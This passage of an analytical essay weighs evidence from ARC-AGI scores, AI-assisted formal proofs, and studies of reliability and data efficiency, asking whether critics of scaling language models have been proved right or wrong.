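OpenAI used the extra compute to make more attempts at each puzzle, with 6 attempts for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. Each attempt works out to about 55,000 tokens in both settings. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. By ARC Prize's revised estimate, OpenAI's price per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560 for a gain of 12 points.

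OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training set. This was a legitimate use of the set, and the test puzzles were different, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the model could adapt to something wholly new. The o3 released to the public in April 2025 was a different model that used less compute per question, and OpenAI said it had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% to 53%, depending on how long it reasoned. The higher score was still ten times GPT-4o's. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, these scores cannot show how much the training puzzles had helped the earlier version.

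Chollet conceded that o3 was "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never met, and wrote that all intuitions about AI would need updating. He maintained that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored under 3%. He also maintained that just making GPT-4 bigger would never have produced o3's results. His main evidence, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, is that GPT-4.5 reached only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1.

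| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 10% | 0% | not tested |
| o3 as released (April 2025) | 53% | 2.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on Astra. When ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar game worlds, launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported at the time.

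ARC Prize tested Astra in two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, which raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Sol's 7.8% is from the standard setup, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Hacker News commenter intenex pointed out that ARC Prize estimated about 30% for Sol with a similar adapter.

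ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the organization's staff had wrongly expected an AI to need many more moves than a person to learn a game, even one it could win. Astra needed 52% fewer moves per level on average than the typical human player. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

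Chollet has replaced his test twice without changing his standard for AGI. He had said repeatedly before o3 that passing ARC-AGI would not amount to AGI, and he acknowledged each pass. His stated end point is the day when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard is flawed because it depends on how hard people try to make such tasks.

### A new mechanism, or more learning?

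Chollet also concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything", though he was guessing about its design, which OpenAI had not published. He supposed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, used a second model to judge them, and depended on reasoning examples labeled by human experts. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the programmer Simon Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model.

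OpenAI's Nat McAleese gave a plainer account on the day of the announcement, saying that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from doing more of it. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed publicly that this method could work. It took an ordinary pretrained model, gave it no human examples of reasoning, and rewarded it for answers that passed an automatic check. The model's score on the olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search Chollet had in mind but could not get it to work at scale.

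So Chollet was right that pretraining alone was not enough and that progress took a new idea, but the idea was a training method, not a new architecture. Scores on his ARC benchmark may also understate what the older models could do. Language models read a grid as a long string of digits, so they can lose their place in it. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas took a puzzle that o1-mini could solve and duplicated every row and column. The model consistently failed the enlarged version, although the rule was no harder.

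Defenders of scaling saw o3 as another case of the bitter lesson. Reinforcement learning is a general method, nobody had to build in a theory of objects or causes, and OpenAI reported in April 2025 that more compute improved it much as more compute had improved pretraining. This is a fair reading of what worked, and OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper had suggested the approach beforehand.

Others had expected size alone to be enough, and they cannot claim o3 as a success for that view. After NeurIPS 2025, Marcus wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that more and more major figures in the field were abandoning it. He cited Richard Sutton's keynote, which raised serious concerns about the current approach, though Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* had never been an argument for language models in particular.

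Marcus took the same events as evidence for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The puzzle results offer little support for this. By Chollet's own account, o3 reasoned in ordinary language and did not run any programs. Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about the games, but it reached 99.9% without a tool for running code. When ARC Prize separately tested it with such a tool, it built small software libraries for individual games. Defenders of symbols can still cite the automatic checkers used in training, which are conventional programs, but these only assess whether the model's answer was right and contain no theory of how to reach one.

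### The Riemann hypothesis

Results in mathematics support Marcus better. In February 2025 he predicted that reasoning models would help mainly in math and coding, where developers can produce huge amounts of verified training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was the greatest success of that kind so far. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

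Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers within a day, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the two organizations behind Lean and its library as having "full confidence" in it.

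Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He credited Alpöge's guidance, Lean, which he called a symbolic AI system, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not carry over to much else.

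He is partly right about human guidance. In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and steered it to the right place to apply them. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him, and he credits it with a step that he expected would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. An earlier attempt also suggests that the steering mattered. Anthropic had reported a new result about the same function that was a byproduct of a request that did not settle the hypothesis.

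The argument about Lean is weaker. Marcus's opponents say that he has relabeled formal verification as symbolic AI. Lean checks proofs and can fill in routine steps, but the ideas have to come from a person or another system. A model can also use Lean's error messages to repair a faulty step, and developers can reward a model in training for proofs that pass. Lean is therefore a valuable tool, and combining it with a neural network is neurosymbolic in a broad sense, but Marcus had claimed more than that a network would benefit from a proof checker.

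Andrew Lampinen, who researches both AI and cognitive science, adds that neural networks using symbols as tools is an old idea in connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple units. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues described how a person does long multiplication by writing down each small step, so that the brain only has to recognize simple patterns while the symbols stay on paper. If a network learns to use Lean in this way, both camps predicted it, so the result can't be used to tell which camp is right.

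They also disagree about how widely such methods apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks they should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested. Marcus would say that this leaves out most of business and medicine. Yudkowsky replies that the things that can be tested include making better AI.

Less than two weeks after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published a result that depended less on human guidance. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the trivial cases, into itself. The answer is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) records that Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the paper and its Lean version, and that Anthropic's researchers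 confirmed the work and improved the presentation. The Lean version passed three separate proof checkers. Marcus could still be right that Claude needed Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis, but a model has now settled a decades-old problem with an argument it found itself.

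## Why did criticism turn to reliability and data efficiency, and does it hold?

As models passed more of the tests critics had set, critics shifted from saying that models could not do certain tasks to questioning their reliability and data efficiency. Reliability means being right consistently, across repeated tries and small changes to a question. Data efficiency is how much a learner achieves with a given amount of training data, and critics compare models with children on this measure.

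Both complaints date from the GPT-3 period, so critics did not invent them to replace ones that had failed. Marcus and Davis concluded in 2020 that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world, and Steven Pinker compared its training text with what children need. But in 2020 critics offered unreliable answers as evidence that the model understood nothing. By 2026, when models were proving famous theorems, critics often claimed only that the models were unreliable.

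### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that pretraining would make language models unreliable in a particular way. Because pretraining teaches a model to predict likely text, they expected it to do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

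They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31. In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 12 is much rarer online than a shift of 13. GPT-4 wrongly decoded a shift-12 sentence about something that nobody had exactly planned as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

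McCoy and colleagues picked tasks they expected to be hard for the models, so the scores do not show how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. Their evidence is the difference in scores between matched cases, which they had predicted from how the models were trained.

A year later, the same team repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1 for *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Reasoning training had nearly removed the penalty for rare tasks. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for the usual first letter. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, such as by asking it to sort a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". o1 also still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. On the shift cipher, it scored 92% on the most likely answers and 47% on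 the least likely. On all four tasks that tested this effect, it tended to write more reasoning before it reached an unlikely answer.

o1 was much better than GPT-4 at both ends, but the gap between the ends did not shrink. It was 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4. This supports the view that next-word prediction has a lasting effect on a model, but not the view that such a model cannot learn a general procedure, because o1 mostly could. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding parts that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code.

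### Changed numbers and stray clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a stronger conclusion from a similar idea in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these versions. Most did worse than on the originals, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

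Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to math problems that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses cut one small model's accuracy by over 65 points, and o1-preview's accuracy also fell significantly. The researchers hypothesized that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

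Some of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic is weaker than it looks. The paper presents it as striking that a model's score could vary by 12 to 15 points between sets of 100 questions built from the same templates. But if a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically lie about 16 points apart. Differences in difficulty between the questions would reduce this somewhat, but any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a student, would show a spread of roughly that size.

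In the most careful rebuttal, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Apple's team had said the ranges were closely aligned, and this difference explained half of those 8 changes. Changing the prompt format often made the effect disappear. These results remove the support for a general claim about all language models, but the other 12 models may still have been affected, since a test with 100 original questions can easily miss a small drop.

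Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested such clauses on GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, which caused a similar drop. But many of them were ambiguous. One said that officials had later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which a sensible reader might well use to work out his points. When GPT-5.5 screened the clauses and kept only the truly irrelevant ones, the drop shrank to between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance.

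This rebuttal is good but incomplete. Only 117 of 945 questions survived the screening, a second model used for the same screening gave different results for many of them, and a filter based on a model's judgment may remove the questions that models find confusing. Ambiguity also doesn't excuse the kiwi answer, because smaller kiwis still count toward the total. It is fair to conclude that the 2024 models were too ready to use every number in a question and that the newer ones mostly aren't.

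Models are still sensitive to wording. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. The models therefore probably answered some of the published questions correctly because those questions were in their training data.

### Long puzzles and small errors

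Apple's second paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), caused a bigger argument. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

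On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

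*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found a clear mistake in how Apple's team scored another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the team marked models as failing those cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this and gives the general rule that a boat for k people, where k is three or less, can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across. Three pairs can therefore cross with a boat for two, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on that case still counts.

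Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of output tokens or stopped early to save them. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes 330,000 tokens, five times the limit in Apple's tests. But as Lawsen acknowledges, most models had failed before nine disks, where a full solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote one correctly, though programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks. The models evidently knew the procedure but often failed to carry it out move by move, which is a failure of reliability and a much narrower finding than Apple's title suggests.

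Long tasks are hard for any system that makes small errors, because the errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting through n steps is

$$P = p^n$$

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument in 2023 to claim that models which write one token at a time are bound to stray from correct answers.

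The argument depends on both conditions. Errors are often not independent. If a model completely misunderstands one job in a hundred and does the other 99 perfectly, its accuracy per step is 99% and it also completes 99% of the jobs. Correction matters even more. If a model, or a tool it uses, catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. The table shows the effect on the Tower of Hanoi.

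| Disks | Moves | Success with 1% slips per move | Success if nine in ten slips are repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Compounding can therefore make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse, but it does not fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, but from eight disks on, almost all the solutions in its reasoning were wrong. If it had erred at a constant rate per move and solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, it should have solved about two thirds of the eight-disk ones. Either the model stopped before finishing, as Lawsen thinks, or its accuracy per move fell as the puzzles grew.

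With a good enough checker, the length of a task is not much of an obstacle. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error in each line would almost certainly have ruined it. Self-checking works less well when the model judges its answer by the same mistaken idea that produced it, and much work has no checker like Lean.

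In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they center their criticism on a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. This shows a gap, but to show that it is growing they would need the same measurement at several dates, which they plan to make. Narayanan has also written that the agents' weaknesses in creativity and judgment could be overcome in the near future, and he declined to base his wider argument on them.

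### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives the best current measurement of reliability on simple tasks. The team at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

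The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). All five solved something in every group at least once, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

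Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four questions will get all four right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The questions are also a biased sample, because the team kept only those that would look absurd to fail and that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. Marcus and Davis chose their 2020 prompts in a broadly similar way, so neither set can show how often models fail in daily use. The newer exam is still far better evidence, because it has more questions, repeats them and scores everything.

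Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Only six of the 136 groups test causal or commonsense physical reasoning, the subjects on which Marcus and Davis had shown GPT-3 failing. Perhaps the writers could no longer find many such questions that current models fail. The critics were right that reliability would remain a problem, but the weakness is now mostly in visual perception rather than in understanding, which was the subject of the 2020 critique.

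People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on everyday reasoning questions and later retested each person on the ones they had got wrong. The second answers agreed only moderately with the first. The retest covered only mistakes, so it tells us little about how dependable people are when they know the answer, and most adults would presumably count the mugs correctly every time. Still, a critic who demands consistency from a machine should measure it in people too.

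### The child's hundred million words

Language models train on far more language than children hear. A child hears roughly 100 million words in about a decade. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, some 3,000 times as many, or a little over 2,000 times as many after adjusting for tokens being shorter than words on average. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times the child's total without that adjustment.

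In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, a larger figure because he also considered younger children and newer models. He suggested three possible explanations: children may start with some concepts already in place, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn from interacting with other people. Only the first is clearly an argument for innate structure. The other two concern what children learn from, and a general learning method could in principle use the same sources.

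The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests the comparison experimentally. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organizers supply a collection with plenty of transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. They test whether the model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and how well it can be adapted to other language tasks.

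In the first year, the winning design scored better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly failed. In 2024 the winner combined next-word prediction with filling in missing words, and no entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baseline. Models that used more computing power tended to score higher, so for 2025 the organizers limited how many times a model could go through its data. They also added a category in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback. New architectures and training objectives again did best.

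These results contradict the claim that a network needs vast amounts of text to learn most of English grammar. They provide less evidence about the rest of what a ten-year-old can do, such as holding a conversation or explaining why a tower of blocks fell. Results from the category with a teacher also need careful interpretation, because the teacher has usually learned from far more text than any child hears.

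The limited supply of text gives AI developers their own reason to study data efficiency. In September 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could be trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They reused the text many times, applied much stronger safeguards against memorizing it, and combined the predictions of several large models. They estimated that this matched a standard method given about five times as much data. In 2026 the company Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency in a similar contest with 100 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a child encounters.

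A factor of ten is much smaller than 3,000, and dividing 3,000 by ten does not give the remaining gap, because these experiments measure how well a small model predicts text, not how close it comes to GPT-3 or a child. They do show that some of the inefficiency came from the choices of developers, who had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. The methods that helped were general ones that use more computing power, and none depended on a theory of how children think.

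### Evolution, eyesight and money

Defenders of scaling often reply that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years before any child starts learning, so pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood combined. This reply has some merit, but it means accepting that people are born with useful structure, which is part of what the critics argued. The amount evolution can have stored is also limited, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Evolution could have passed on a good learning method and some useful biases, but nothing like a finished set of connections.

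Another reply is that counting words leaves out most of what children take in. LeCun, himself a critic of relying on language models, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently without any of it. Sight therefore can't be what enables children to learn language from so few words, though it may well help them learn word meanings and physical common sense.

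Some direct evidence comes from Brenden Lake, who had argued in 2017 that machines needed richer models of the world. In 2024 he, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a general neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn on one small child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covered only 22 kinds of object, but the network had learned them from a tiny part of one child's experience, with no built-in knowledge of objects.

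Some defenders of scaling say that data inefficiency does not matter if companies can buy enough data and computing power. That is often a good answer for engineering, but it does not answer the scientific question of whether people learn as these models do, because a large difference in data is evidence that they learn differently. Companies also cannot buy text that nobody has written, so inefficiency should hurt most in languages with few speakers, new fields of research and the unwritten habits of a particular workplace. Even there, a model that learned slowly in pretraining may adapt quickly afterward, as Astra did with the games of ARC-AGI-3.

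### What would refute the critique

Apple's papers come close to claiming that models do not "truly" reason. That claim is hard to test, because a critic can take any error as confirmation and explain any success as pattern matching. The claims about reliability and data efficiency can be stated in a way that evidence could show to be false.

The reliability claim would be that leading models are less consistent than competent people on the same work. To test it, someone would have to choose questions without first checking which ones models fail, include images and open-ended tasks, and give people the same repeated and reworded questions as the models. Judges of the open-ended work should not know whether a person or a model produced it. If a model matched the people on all these tests, the critique would be wrong for that kind of work, even if someone could still find a question it got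 wrong. If the gap stayed the same through several generations of models, defenders of scaling would have to explain why.

The claim about data efficiency would be that a general network cannot reach a ten-year-old's command of language from 100 million words. A model that did so from randomly initialized weights, without help from a model trained on more text, would refute it. The test would have to cover meaning, conversation and the use of newly learned words as well as grammar. If the successful model had rules of grammar or concepts of objects built in, that would support the cognitive scientists. If it had only a better general learning method, they could no longer argue that children's efficiency proves such structure is necessary, though the result would also show that training on ever more text had never been the only way. A better chatbot trained on another ten trillion tokens would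 not be evidence for either side.
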